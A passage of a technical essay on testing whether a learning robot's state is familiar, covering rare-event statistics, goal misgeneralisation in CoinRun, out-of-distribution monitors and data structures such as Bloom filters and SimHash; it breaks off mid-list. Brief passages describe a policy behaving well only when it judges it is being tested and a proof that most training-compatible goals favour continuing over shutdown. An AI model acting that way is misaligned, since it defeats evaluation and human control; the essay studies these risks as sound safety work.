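When chance affects the results of actions, the robot may not retrace its earlier run. Rosolia and Borrelli state that disturbances remove all their guarantees. Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, explain that each stored run reflects one sequence of disturbances. Under a different sequence, the same policy can start from the same visited state and reach a state that is neither stored nor safe. They restore the guarantee for linear systems with a known model and disturbances of limited size. The safe set then has to allow for every disturbance within the limit, including those that never occurred.

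Without such a limit, the builder can only estimate the risk from the number of passes. Suppose each crossing of a cell has the same unknown chance p of harm, independently of the others. The chance of n harmless crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 300 harmless passes, the builder can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1% per pass. If the robot crosses the cell 50 times a day, a 1% risk averages one collision every two days.

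A familiarity test may accept a state on much less evidence than it takes to show that the state is safe. One harmless visit satisfies the exact-visit test but rules out only a risk of harm above 95% per visit. Under a count rule that requires 30 visits, the risk could still be nearly 10% even if all 30 were harmless. Bringing the limit down to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless visits to that one state.

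The 95% also applies to only one state at a time. If 1,000 states each had a true risk of 1%, about 49 of them would have a clean record after 300 passes each, and a builder looking for clean records would pick those 49. Passes are also weaker evidence if they come from early training, when the robot was following a different policy, or if they all took place on the same dry morning.

### The same state under a different policy

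Even a perfect record is weak evidence of safety if the agent now acts differently. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) use a small example in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* to argue that safety is a property of policies, not of sets of states. They call a policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone stops it, the agent can still return home with probability at least δ.

In their example, the agent begins in a state S. One policy takes action a twice, then alternates between b and a, and is safe at a level of 0.8. Another takes a once, then repeats c, and is certain to end in a state with no way out. Both policies take action a in S and pass through a second state, B. Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" would be a correct label for B under both policies.

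Moldovan and Abbeel add that safety depends on how often the agent visits a state. Suppose the slippery cell carries a 1% risk of harm per pass. A robot that crosses it once has a 99% chance of avoiding harm, but one that crosses it 300 times has only about a 5% chance, even though the cell and the action are the same each time.

Schmalz and Jain nevertheless speak of safe states, which is compatible with Moldovan and Abbeel's objection because Schmalz and Jain require certainty. An agent that takes only actions whose every possible result is a safe state can never fail. Once a builder accepts some risk, small risks add up over time, and the total depends on the policy. Most real robots carry some risk, so the objection applies to them.

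A frozen network that always picks its top-rated action will act the same way whenever it receives the same input. But some policies choose at random among several actions, and any retraining can change what the network does in every state. After an update, the old visited set no longer shows how the robot will behave in the states it contains.

Copying earlier actions approximately may not be enough either. García and Fernández tried to reproduce a helicopter controller by storing what it did over 100 episodes, about 600,000 cases, and then performing the action stored for the nearest state. The copy kept crashing. In their explanation, the stored action often differed slightly from the controller's choice, and these differences accumulated until the helicopter was far from every stored state. They got better results when they returned control to the original controller in each unknown state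 and stored what it did there. On a car-parking task, this method learned to copy the controller without a collision.

A policy may also act differently depending on whether it classifies a situation as a test. If it behaves well only in situations it classifies as tests, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Unfamiliar states can also be unsafe in a way that is hard to notice. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

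Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can reach states that an incompetent one never would.

The agent sometimes collects the coin, but mostly because the coin is in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the problem, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent did slightly better than a policy that treats the coin as invisible.

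An exact-visit test would flag a level with a moved coin, since no such state occurred in training, but a test with a tolerance might well not, because the coin fills only a small part of the picture. Once the agent has run past the coin and can no longer see it, the picture may contain nothing unusual. A monitor for erratic movement wouldn't help either, because the agent is playing well. Similarly, if the warehouse's loading bay stood in the north-east corner throughout training and the company then moves it, the robot may drive smoothly to the old corner.

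The same game also has unfamiliar states that are safe. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level then collected coins placed anywhere. The agent had never seen a coin on the left, so a strict familiarity test would have stopped it there unnecessarily.

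Training an agent on a few different positions doesn't always teach it to cope with new ones. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### Why training leaves new states open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a formal account of what went wrong in CoinRun. It divides states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not, and represents a goal as a list θ of rewards, one for each state. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every θ for which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each visited state.

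In CoinRun, this set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". The two goals lead to the same actions in every state the agent visited in training, so reward in those states could not distinguish between them. They lead to different actions only in states that training never reached.

More generally, changing the rewards of states the agent never visited doesn't change the rewards it received in training. If there are ten unvisited states and each could have a reward of 0 or 1, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different goals give identical rewards in training. The best actions in the unvisited states may be quite different under each goal.

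This argument works best for unvisited states that the agent could not have reached during training, such as those with the bay in a different corner. If a goal gave a huge reward to an unvisited state one step off the usual route, the best action for a far-sighted agent with that goal would have been to go there. The trained agent didn't, so its behaviour is some evidence against that goal.

Krakovna and Kramar prove that, in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or carry on, most goals compatible with its training favour carrying on. To simplify the proof, they assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, that the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards, and that no state visited in training can be reached from the new one.

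The random choice is the weakest of these assumptions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, but the agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases. Something in the network or the learning algorithm favoured colour. So behaviour in new states may be quite regular even when the training rewards don't determine it. Engineers may be able to predict it from experiments, but they can't predict it from the training record.

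### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

If unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, it might be better to predict failure directly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues for this in image classifiers. It defines a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. An out-of-distribution detector should flag inputs that don't resemble the training data, while an out-of-model-scope detector should flag inputs on which this particular model is wrong. The same software can be used for either task, so the choice mainly affects how a builder judges the results.

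Guérin and colleagues tested two kinds of network on 27 collections of unusual images, for a total of 54 scenarios. Some images showed objects that the network had no label for, some were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and some contained small changes designed to fool the network. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flagged every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one.

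Even this detector missed many of the networks' errors. In most experiments with unknown objects, it missed more than 7% of the errors, because the networks also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or designed to deceive, and it also rejected many correct answers on those images.

Both problems can be large. One of their networks labelled 93.7% of ordinary images correctly and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Given 1,000 of each, it would make 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the bright ones. A detector that flags all the bright images and nothing else would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%), but 804 of its 1,000 alarms would be for images the network had labelled correctly.

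The scoring method also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out as the most cautious when they scored the monitors on spotting unusual images. A builder who picks a monitor by its out-of-distribution score may therefore pick the wrong one for safety.

They also tested removing bad examples from the training record. Builders normally use all the training images to teach a monitor what is normal, including those the network mislabels. One of their networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out the mislabelled images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were justified. The gain is small, and they measured it for only one monitor, but the step takes almost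 no extra work. The equivalent for the warehouse robot is to keep jams and collisions out of the states that count as normal.

Later work uses the term differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an image out of model scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output should depend. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when those features are absent, and the paper recommends discarding the output in that case. A monitor can check for the features in flight without knowing the correct answer. But the output can still be wrong when all the features are present, so this test is narrower than the one Guérin and colleagues proposed.

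For an agent, the direct approach requires data on what happens after each state. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label immediately, but a robot's push may turn out to be a mistake only 20 steps later. The relay experiment by Lan and colleagues comes close to the measurement a builder would need, because it recorded how often walking agents fell when they started from other agents' states. Without such a record, the builder couldn't tell that an alarm in those states would be useful for Humanoid but mostly needless for Ant.

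A builder can collect such data in a simulator, but not for hazards that nobody thought to simulate. For those, unfamiliarity may be the only warning. In *Controlling in Distribution*, a set of lecture notes on robot safety, Bajcsy cautions that a learned model may perform poorly even on familiar inputs, but still considers it useful to keep a robot where its inputs are familiar. The notes also describe a controller that treats physical hazards and states of high model uncertainty as two separate sets and avoids both.

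## How much of the safe state space training can cover

On the warehouse floor, the robot and each of the five crates can be in any of 100 cells. If items may share a cell, that makes 100⁶, or 10¹², possible arrangements. In a billion training steps, the robot can visit at most a billion of them, or 0.1%. At 10,000 simulated steps per second, those steps would take about 28 hours. Visiting every arrangement would take more than three years, even if the robot never repeated one. With a sixth crate, it would take more than 300 years.

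Some arrangements are unsafe, so training may cover a larger share of the safe arrangements than of all arrangements. If half of all arrangements are safe, a billion steps can reach at most 0.2% of the safe ones. The limit rises to 10% only if one arrangement in 100 is safe.

Continuous states have to be divided into cells before they can be counted. Mittag and colleagues test their detectors on a policy trained for 210,000 steps in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft using its thrusters. Each state has six continuous variables (two for position, two for speed, one for tilt and one for how fast the tilt changes) and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. Dividing each continuous variable into ten ranges gives 10⁶ × 2 × 2, or 4 million, cells, and 210,000 steps can reach at most about 5% of them.

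Ten ranges are coarse. If the ten ranges for the angle cover a full turn, an upright lander and one leaning by 30 degrees can be in the same cell. With 20 ranges per variable there are 256 million cells, and the same training reaches at most 0.08% of them.

### Why cell counts overstate the problem

Many of these cells can't occur. The lander's legs can't touch the ground while it is high in the air, and two crates can't occupy the same warehouse cell. The crates are also identical, so swapping two of them doesn't produce a new state. There are about 75 million ways to place five identical crates in separate cells. That leaves 95 cells for the robot, for a total of about 7.2 billion states. By this count, the same billion steps on the same floor could reach up to 14% of the states.

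The robot can't reach all 7.2 billion states either. A crate against a wall stays against it, because the robot can't get behind the crate to push it away. If every episode starts from the same layout, training may never reach a large part of the 7.2 billion states.

Other states can occur but don't matter for the job. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain, and Hodge and colleagues use this concept to separate three kinds of gap in what a model has learned. For a car built for European roads, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may include too few images of the sign for the model to learn it. The model can also fail to learn a sign because of how the engineers set up its training. Only the second gap is a shortage of data, so more training data won't necessarily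 close the third.

Trained agents also visit only a small part of the states that their environment allows. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves this for a simplified neural network in an environment without randomness. The states that the agent reaches shortly after leaving a given state lie close to a surface of at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of quantities the agent controls. This bound doesn't depend on how many numbers describe the state.

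They checked it on a system with one control and up to ten state variables, in which a suitable control signal could bring the system to any state. The states their policies reached still filled no more than about three dimensions. Dividing each of the ten variables into ten ranges gives 10 billion cells, but a three-dimensional surface would cross only some thousands of them. The estimated dimension also stayed below the bound in four simulated robot tasks.

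This makes it easier to cover the states that a policy reaches by itself, but not those that something else causes. For example, a worker who nudges the robot or moves a crate can create a state that is safe but far from anything in training.

### The chance of meeting something new

For a robot at work, the share of states it has visited matters less than how often it will meet one it hasn't. Statisticians call this quantity the missing mass:

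M = Σ p(s), summed over all states s that are not in V,

where V is the visited set and p(s) is the share of its steps that the robot spends in s. A robot that has visited only 0.1% of the possible arrangements has a missing mass of just 2% if it spends 98% of its time in them.

Ecologists make the same distinction when they sample animals. *STADS* (2018), which applies their methods to software testing, defines *species coverage* as the share of all species that a sample includes. *Sample coverage* is the share of all individual animals that belong to those species. Sample coverage can be high while species coverage is low if most species are rare.

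The missing mass is easier to estimate than the number of states. The usual method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who applied it to wartime code-breaking. Remove one visit from the training record and check whether its state still appears in the rest. If it doesn't, that visit would have been new to an agent with all the other experience. Repeating this for every visit gives the share that would have been new. A state disappears from the record in this way only if the agent visited it exactly once, so:

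M ≈ n₁/n,

where n₁ is the number of states visited once and n is the total number of visits. Suppose the warehouse record contains a million visits and 20,000 states that occur once. The estimated chance that the next step leads to a new state is 20,000/1,000,000, or 2%. If steps were independent, the chance of at least one new state in a run of 100 steps would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The method needs no guess about how many states exist. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) proves that for n independent draws the expected squared error is at most 5/(n − 2), and cites a sharper bound of 1/n from earlier work. With a million independent visits, the sharper bound gives a typical error of no more than 0.1 percentage points.

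A similar formula works for the count rule, which treats a state as familiar only after several visits. The chance that the next state is one the agent has visited exactly r times is about (r + 1)nᵣ₊₁/n, where nᵣ₊₁ is the number of states visited r + 1 times. If 9,000 states occur twice in the warehouse record, the robot will spend about 1.8% of its steps in states it has visited once. A rule that requires two visits would flag about 3.8% of steps, compared with 2% for a rule that requires one.

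### When the estimate fails

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that visits are independent draws from a single distribution. A training record breaks both assumptions.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows that correlated steps can badly mislead the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. Consider a process that stays where it is with probability 1 − p at each step and otherwise jumps to a state picked at random. Suppose p is 1%, there are a million states and the record covers a million steps. The process jumps only about 10,000 times, so about 99% of the states remain unseen, and the missing mass is also about 99%. But the process usually stays in a state for many steps, so only about 100 states appear exactly once, and the estimate is 0.01%. A robot that often waits a long time in one place would leave a similar record.

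For each visit, their fix, WingIt, ignores all visits fewer than τ steps before or after it and checks whether the same state appears anywhere else in the record. A program can do this quickly by storing the first and last time each state was visited. A visit counts as new if both times are less than τ steps away. In the example above, a window of several hundred steps would cover nearly every stay, and the estimate would rise close to the true 99%.

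The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the current state depends little on the starting state. A long mixing time also makes the record less informative. Pananjady and colleagues show that n steps are about as informative as n/t independent draws, where t is the mixing time. If the warehouse floor takes 1,000 steps to mix, a million steps are equivalent to about 1,000 draws, and the typical error is around three percentage points. With an estimate of 2%, the true missing mass could then be almost zero or 5%.

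Correlation also makes the figure of 87% per run unreliable, because new states tend to occur together. Once a crate is in an unusual place, every later state in the run may be new. Suppose the million visits came from 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, and only 600 of those episodes contain a state that appears in no other episode. Leaving out whole episodes instead of single visits gives an estimate of 6% for the chance that the next episode will contain a new state. This calculation is sounder if each episode starts afresh, because the episodes are then independent, unlike the steps within them.

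The second assumption fails because the policy changes during training. States that the robot visited once in its early, nearly random episodes inflate the estimate if the finished policy never visits them. The remedy is to freeze the policy, run it for a few thousand fresh episodes and count how often it enters a state missing from the training record. The result still applies only to the conditions that produced those episodes. If they came from a simulator in which nobody leaves a crate in the doorway, the estimate omits that risk.

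A builder also can't easily extend a one-step estimate to a forecast for a year of work. The classical formula estimates how many new species will appear in a further sample of size m, after a first sample of size n. As Chatterjee and colleagues explain, it multiplies the number of species seen r times by a weight of about (m/n)ʳ, with signs that alternate as r increases. If the robot takes ten million steps in its first year, after a million in the record, an error of one in the number of states seen five times shifts the forecast by about 100,000 new states.

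### A wider tolerance and a ledge

Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every state in the record occurs once and the Good-Turing estimate is close to 100%. The builder therefore has to group similar states before applying the estimate. Koukos and Glykos (2013) faced this problem in *On the application of Good-Turing statistics to quantify convergence of biomolecular simulations*, because the shapes of simulated molecules change continuously. They wanted to estimate the probability that an important configuration had not yet appeared in a simulation.

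Their method stored the distance between every pair of recorded structures, or about a trillion numbers for a million structures. *Quantifying the uncertainty of molecular dynamics simulations* (Tsampazi and Glykos, 2026) describes a version whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of structures. A robot with a long record of continuous states would need something similar.

For the robot, grouping means choosing a tolerance, the maximum distance from a training state at which another state still counts as familiar. A wider tolerance raises coverage but can also include unsafe states. Suppose the robot drives along a straight 10-metre platform, closed at one end and with a drop at the other. The builder keeps four positions from its training, at 1, 4, 7 and 9.5 metres from the closed end.

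| Tolerance | Safe floor that counts as familiar | Space beyond the edge that counts as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 4 m (40%) | None |
| 1 m | 7.5 m (75%) | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 m | 10 m (100%) | 1 m |

The position at 9.5 metres is half a metre from the drop, so it limits the tolerance to half a metre everywhere. Without this safe visit in the record, the builder could use a tolerance of 1.5 metres and cover 85% of the platform without accepting any space beyond the edge.

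A separate tolerance for each stored position would be better. Suppose the robot measured its distance to the edge, cᵢ, at each stored position i, and that this distance changes by at most L metres for every metre the robot moves. Then every position less than cᵢ/L from position i is safe. With L = 1, this rule accepts the whole platform and nothing beyond the edge.

The rule works only with a measurement that changes gradually. A record of whether the robot fell doesn't work, because it switches from "no" to "yes" at the edge without warning. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) note in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that much earlier work on safe exploration assumed some regularity of this kind, either in how safe the states are or in what actions do. This assumption fails when a crate blocks the only aisle.

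### How trained agents behave in states they haven't visited

A generous tolerance makes sense if the agent copes well in new states close to familiar ones. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that coped very badly. The agent played Amidar, a video game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, earns points for each new line segment and has to avoid five enemies. It was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

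Every training game began in the same state. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game so they could change one thing at a time, for example by filling in a segment before play started. Filling in a segment brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but in one example its reward fell by a factor of about ten. When they filled in a few segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it.

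Agents could learn to handle these states. Those trained on games with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's usual reward, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%. The original agent overestimated its future reward in the states it hadn't trained on, so its estimates couldn't be relied on to reveal poor performance there.

The agent performed worse in states further from the training states, with distance measured in the last layer of its network. This gives some support to a familiarity test based on distance. It also suggests that the distance should depend on how the network represents the state, because filling one segment barely changes the screen.

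Lan and colleagues found similar failures five years later in their relay-race experiment. PPO agents on Humanoid seldom fell in ordinary tests, but when started in states from one another's runs, they fell 81.6% of the time. To make sure the states were manageable, the researchers recorded 200 runs by each agent, kept the 100 with the highest reward and took five states from each of those runs.

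Failure rates depended heavily on the training algorithm. On Walker2d, a two-legged body simpler than Humanoid, agents trained with PPO failed from 70.1% of other PPO agents' states. Agents trained with SAC, an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour, failed from 26.9% of other SAC agents' states. On Humanoid, the SAC figure was 38.0%, compared with under 1% in ordinary tests. Training agents to withstand small disturbances in their observations didn't reliably reduce failures.

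Unlike the Amidar agent, the SAC agents gave lower estimates of future reward in states where they were about to fail. On Humanoid, their estimates averaged 590 in their own states. In states taken from other SAC agents, they averaged 305 where the agents succeeded and 103 where they failed. On Hopper, a one-legged body, the averages were 363, 355 and 337, and these differences are probably too small to base an alarm on.

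Both experiments used fairly small networks trained in one fixed environment, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of agents trained in varied environments.

### Training on more states

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents gain by training on states they don't need for the task. In one small example, an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each starting point has its own background colour, so the agent can learn to choose its move by colour alone. A PPO agent solved all four training versions this way and then failed on a white background. Training from every end on every colour removes the link between colour and action, and an agent trained like this did much better on the white background.

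The next experiments used Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, where an agent must reach a goal. The agents trained on 200 versions and were tested on 200 others, whose combinations of doorways and goal never occurred in training. Adding some random moves to a DQN's training data slightly improved its results in the new versions but made its estimates of future reward less accurate.

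The estimates become less accurate because a DQN learns partly from its own estimates. After a step, it adds the reward it received to its estimate for the next state and uses the total to correct its estimate for the previous state. A random move may lead to a state the agent has hardly ever continued from. Its estimate for that state is little more than a guess, but the agent learns from it as if it were correct.

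Explore-Go, which Weltevrede and colleagues propose, avoids most of this problem. At the start of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps, ignoring reward, and then tries to complete the task from wherever it ends up. The main agent learns only from the second part of the episode, in which it follows its own policy long enough to find out how good each state is. This improved results in the new versions for both DQN and PPO, even though the agents learned from fewer steps.

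A rival method that kept exploring throughout training visited a larger share of the possible states and actions, but it did worse in the new versions and had less accurate estimates. So coverage alone doesn't determine how well an agent does in new versions. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully isolate the effect of accurate estimates, and most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place or position.

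The result also affects which states belong in the visited set. If the warehouse robot trains with Explore-Go, its log will contain states from the exploration phase that the main policy never learned from. The builder should leave those states out unless the policy also reached them in the second part of an episode.

### Ways to widen coverage and their limits

Varying the environment is the simplest way to add states. If a simulator places the crates at random and the robot always starts at its dock, there are about 72 million possible layouts. A million episodes would cover at most 1.4% of them. The robot could learn a great deal about crates from that variety, but an exact-visit test would still classify more than 98% of random layouts as new. The builder would need a tolerance or a coarser description of the state to benefit from the variety.

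A simulator can also vary only what someone thought to include. Standards for self-driving cars recommend repeatedly looking for unexpected hazards in real driving and fixing them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them may be too expensive if there are many rare kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and each occurs once in 10 million hours of driving. A car would then meet one about every 1,000 hours. After 100,000 hours of testing, engineers would have found and fixed about 100 kinds, and the car would meet unfixed hazards only about 1% less often.

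Extra starting states let an agent practise in situations that its own policy no longer reaches. Witty and colleagues got their best results by starting each training game with 50 random actions, which almost doubled the reward in the modified games. Lan and colleagues started SAC agents in states taken from separately trained helper agents. With one helper, the failure rate on Humanoid rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent overfitted to that helper's posture. The rate fell to 24.0% with four helpers and 11.4% with eight, but using 16 did not lower it further.

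Training 16 helpers takes a lot of computation, so they also tried restarting the agent from its own earlier states. Its posture had changed during training, and states it had once handled well were often unfamiliar to the current policy. They sampled five earlier states at a time and restarted from the one with the lowest estimated future reward. The failure rate fell to 5.8%, with no more training steps than an ordinary agent. Picking the earlier states at random gave 19.7%, so much of the benefit came from choosing states with low estimated reward. The agent restarted from low-reward states still failed 25.2% of the time on the most unfamiliar postures. The method also requires a simulator that can be put into any stored state, which is much harder with a real robot.

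Some states are too dangerous to practise in at all. Roderick and colleagues use the example of a tightrope walker who prepares to cross between two tall buildings by practising on a rope a few feet off the ground. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, applies this idea to pairs of states and actions. If the agent can't yet establish that a promising route is safe, it tries similar actions in states already established as safe.

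To do this, the agent needs a function α that matches the results of one action with the results of another. If a step on the practice rope leads to position x′, the matching result is position x′ on the real rope. It also needs a limit Δ on how much the chances of matching results can differ:

Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ, summed over all next states s′,

where T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to s′, and s̃ and ã are the matching state and action. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ is 0. If Δ is 0.02, the chance of any particular outcome, such as a fall, can differ by at most one percentage point.

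Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent never takes a dangerous action during training and still learns a policy close to the best safe one. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, and it assumes that the agent is given a set of states and actions known to be safe at the start and that rewards identify immediate danger. They demonstrate the method on two small problems.

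In the warehouse, the robot could learn how crates slide in a wide, empty aisle and apply that knowledge to an aisle beside a ledge. If ten aisles were identical, practice in one would count for all ten. But the agent doesn't discover the analogy or the limit Δ, so the builder has to supply both. A builder who sets Δ to 0 because the aisles look alike may have overlooked a smoother floor beside the ledge, where the same push would send the crate over the edge.

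## Building the test from visited states

The simplest familiarity test keeps a record of every visited state and looks up the current one. This works for a grid with crates, but camera images rarely repeat, so a test on images has to compare the current state with a summary of training. A summary usually takes less memory than a full record, but its errors are harder to predict.

### Exact records

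A program for the warehouse robot first lists the crates' cells in each state in ascending order, so that swapping two identical crates makes no difference. It then adds each visited state to a hash table, where lookup time barely depends on the number of entries. With one byte for the robot's cell and one for each crate's, a billion states take 6 GB, plus the spare space a hash table needs.

The floor has only about 7.2 billion possible states, which allows a smaller record. The program numbers the states, reserves one bit for each and sets a state's bit to 1 when the robot visits it. This record takes 0.9 GB and has no errors. But it grows with the number of possible states, so a sixth crate increases it to 14 GB and an eighth to about 2,100 GB.

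A Bloom filter grows only with the number of visited states. It consists of a row of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions, each of which converts a state into a position in the row. To add a state, the program sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To test a state, it checks the same positions. A single 0 proves that the robot never visited the state. If all the bits are 1, either the robot visited the state or other states happened to set those bits. After n visited states, the chance that a new state passes as familiar is about:

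ε ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With the best choice of k, an error rate of ε requires:

m = −n ln ε / (ln 2)².

An error rate of 1% requires 9.6 bits per visited state and seven hash functions. A billion states take about 1.2 GB, regardless of how many numbers describe each state. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% raises this to 1.8 GB.

A Bloom filter never flags a visited state as new, but it passes some new states as familiar, which is the dangerous error for a safety monitor. *Approximate Novelty Search* (2021) uses Bloom filters in a planning program, where the same error only makes the search overlook a new possibility. An error rate of 1% also matters little for a robot crossing unfamiliar territory, because each step brings a different state and the filter would pass two in a row only about once in 10,000 times. The error matters more if the robot stands still, because the filter always gives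 the same answer for the same state, or if the first new state is the last one before a collision.

The error rate rises if the filter holds more states than it was built for. With two billion states in a filter built for one billion, about 16% of new states pass as visited. A builder who prefers false alarms can use a fixed-size hash table that overwrites old entries when it is full. Because the table stores each state in full, it never passes a new one, but it rejects visited states whose entries have been overwritten.

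For the count rule, which requires several visits, the program replaces each bit with a counter and takes the lowest of a state's k counters as the number of visits. This number can be too high but never too low. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) used six sets of about a million counters each to reward agents for reaching rare states. The agents performed about as well as with exact counts, and the counting took less time.

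### Grids and hash codes

For continuous states, a program can store the visited cells of a grid like the one for LunarLander. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the number of cells grows steeply with the number of variables, and that a grid can put two neighbouring states into different cells.

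HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, has 20 state variables. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 10²⁰ cells. A hash table has to store only the visited cells, so memory is manageable, but a billion steps can reach at most one cell in 100 billion. Also checking the adjacent cells prevents false alarms at the boundaries, but it requires looking up 729 cells with six variables and about 3.5 billion with 20.

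Hash codes offer a way to group states without a grid. Tang and colleagues use SimHash, which turns a state into k bits:

φ(s) = sgn(A g(s)).

The code for a state s is sgn(A g(s)), where g(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state, A is a table of random numbers with k rows, and sgn keeps only the sign of each result. Each row of A defines a random plane through the origin, and the matching bit shows which side the state is on. If the angle between the lists for two states, treated as vectors, is θ, the states have the same code with probability (1 − θ/180°)^k. For an angle of 5 degrees, this probability is 41% with 32 bits and less than 0.1% with 256. Tang and colleagues used 32 bits for simulated robots and 256 for game screens.

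SimHash ignores the magnitude of the state vector, so a robot 2 metres from the dock at 1 metre per second gets the same code as one 4 metres from the dock at 2 metres per second, however many bits the code has. Appending a constant 1 to every vector before hashing solves this, because the two vectors then point in different directions.

The choice of g matters at least as much. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received a bonus for rare codes scored 0 when the codes came from raw pixels and 238 when g divided the screen into squares and recorded the average colours in each. A game score measures a code's quality only indirectly, but small differences between pixels were evidently a poor guide to which situations were new.

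A neural network can also learn the codes. Chen and colleagues use one to replace each state-action pair with a series of labels, one from each of several learned lists. Eight lists of 16 labels would allow about 4.3 billion different series. The program tracks how often each series occurs with a counting Bloom filter and penalises the agent for choosing rare pairs. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on most tasks in a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

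Their network would need changing before it could test states. It is trained to reconstruct only the action from the labels, and it receives the state again as an extra input, so training does little to make the labels record the state. This suits a penalty for unfamiliar actions, but to detect unfamiliar states, the network should be trained to reconstruct the state as well.

### Nearest neighbours

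A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the current state to the kth nearest state in the record. With k = 1, comparing this score with a threshold gives the tolerance test. With a larger k, a single unusual state in training doesn't make all the states near it count as familiar.

The memory and computation needed grow with the length of the record. A billion states with 12 numbers each take 48 GB at four bytes per number, and a simple search calculates a billion distances at every step. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rejects this approach because the resources it needs grow with the agent's history. Search indexes that find approximate neighbours are much faster, but they can overlook a close neighbour and cause a false alarm.

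The builder can also thin out the record by skipping any visited state within θ/2 of one already recorded, where θ is the tolerance. Every visited state will still pass, and so will every state within θ/2 of a visited one. This saves a lot of memory when a robot repeats the same route thousands of times.

*SUN* (2026), an exploration method, stores with each state a count of its neighbours within a fixed radius. The program counts the neighbours when it adds a state, so reading a count later requires no search. This helps an agent choose a goal among its stored states. It helps a monitor less, because a monitor mostly tests states that aren't stored and still has to search for their neighbours.

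Distances also become less informative as the number of variables grows. If 1,000 variables are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distances between random pairs of states typically differ from the average by only about 2%. A nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than any other state. Real observations are less random than this, but this effect is one reason to apply the test to a network's internal features instead of raw pixels.

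### Patterns inside the policy network

Many neural networks consist of layers of ReLU neurons, which output 0 when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A neuron is "on" if its output is above 0. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor from these on-off patterns for image classifiers:

1. After training, run all the training images through the network again.
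2. For each image that the network classifies correctly, store the pattern of one layer near the output, with a separate set of patterns for each class.
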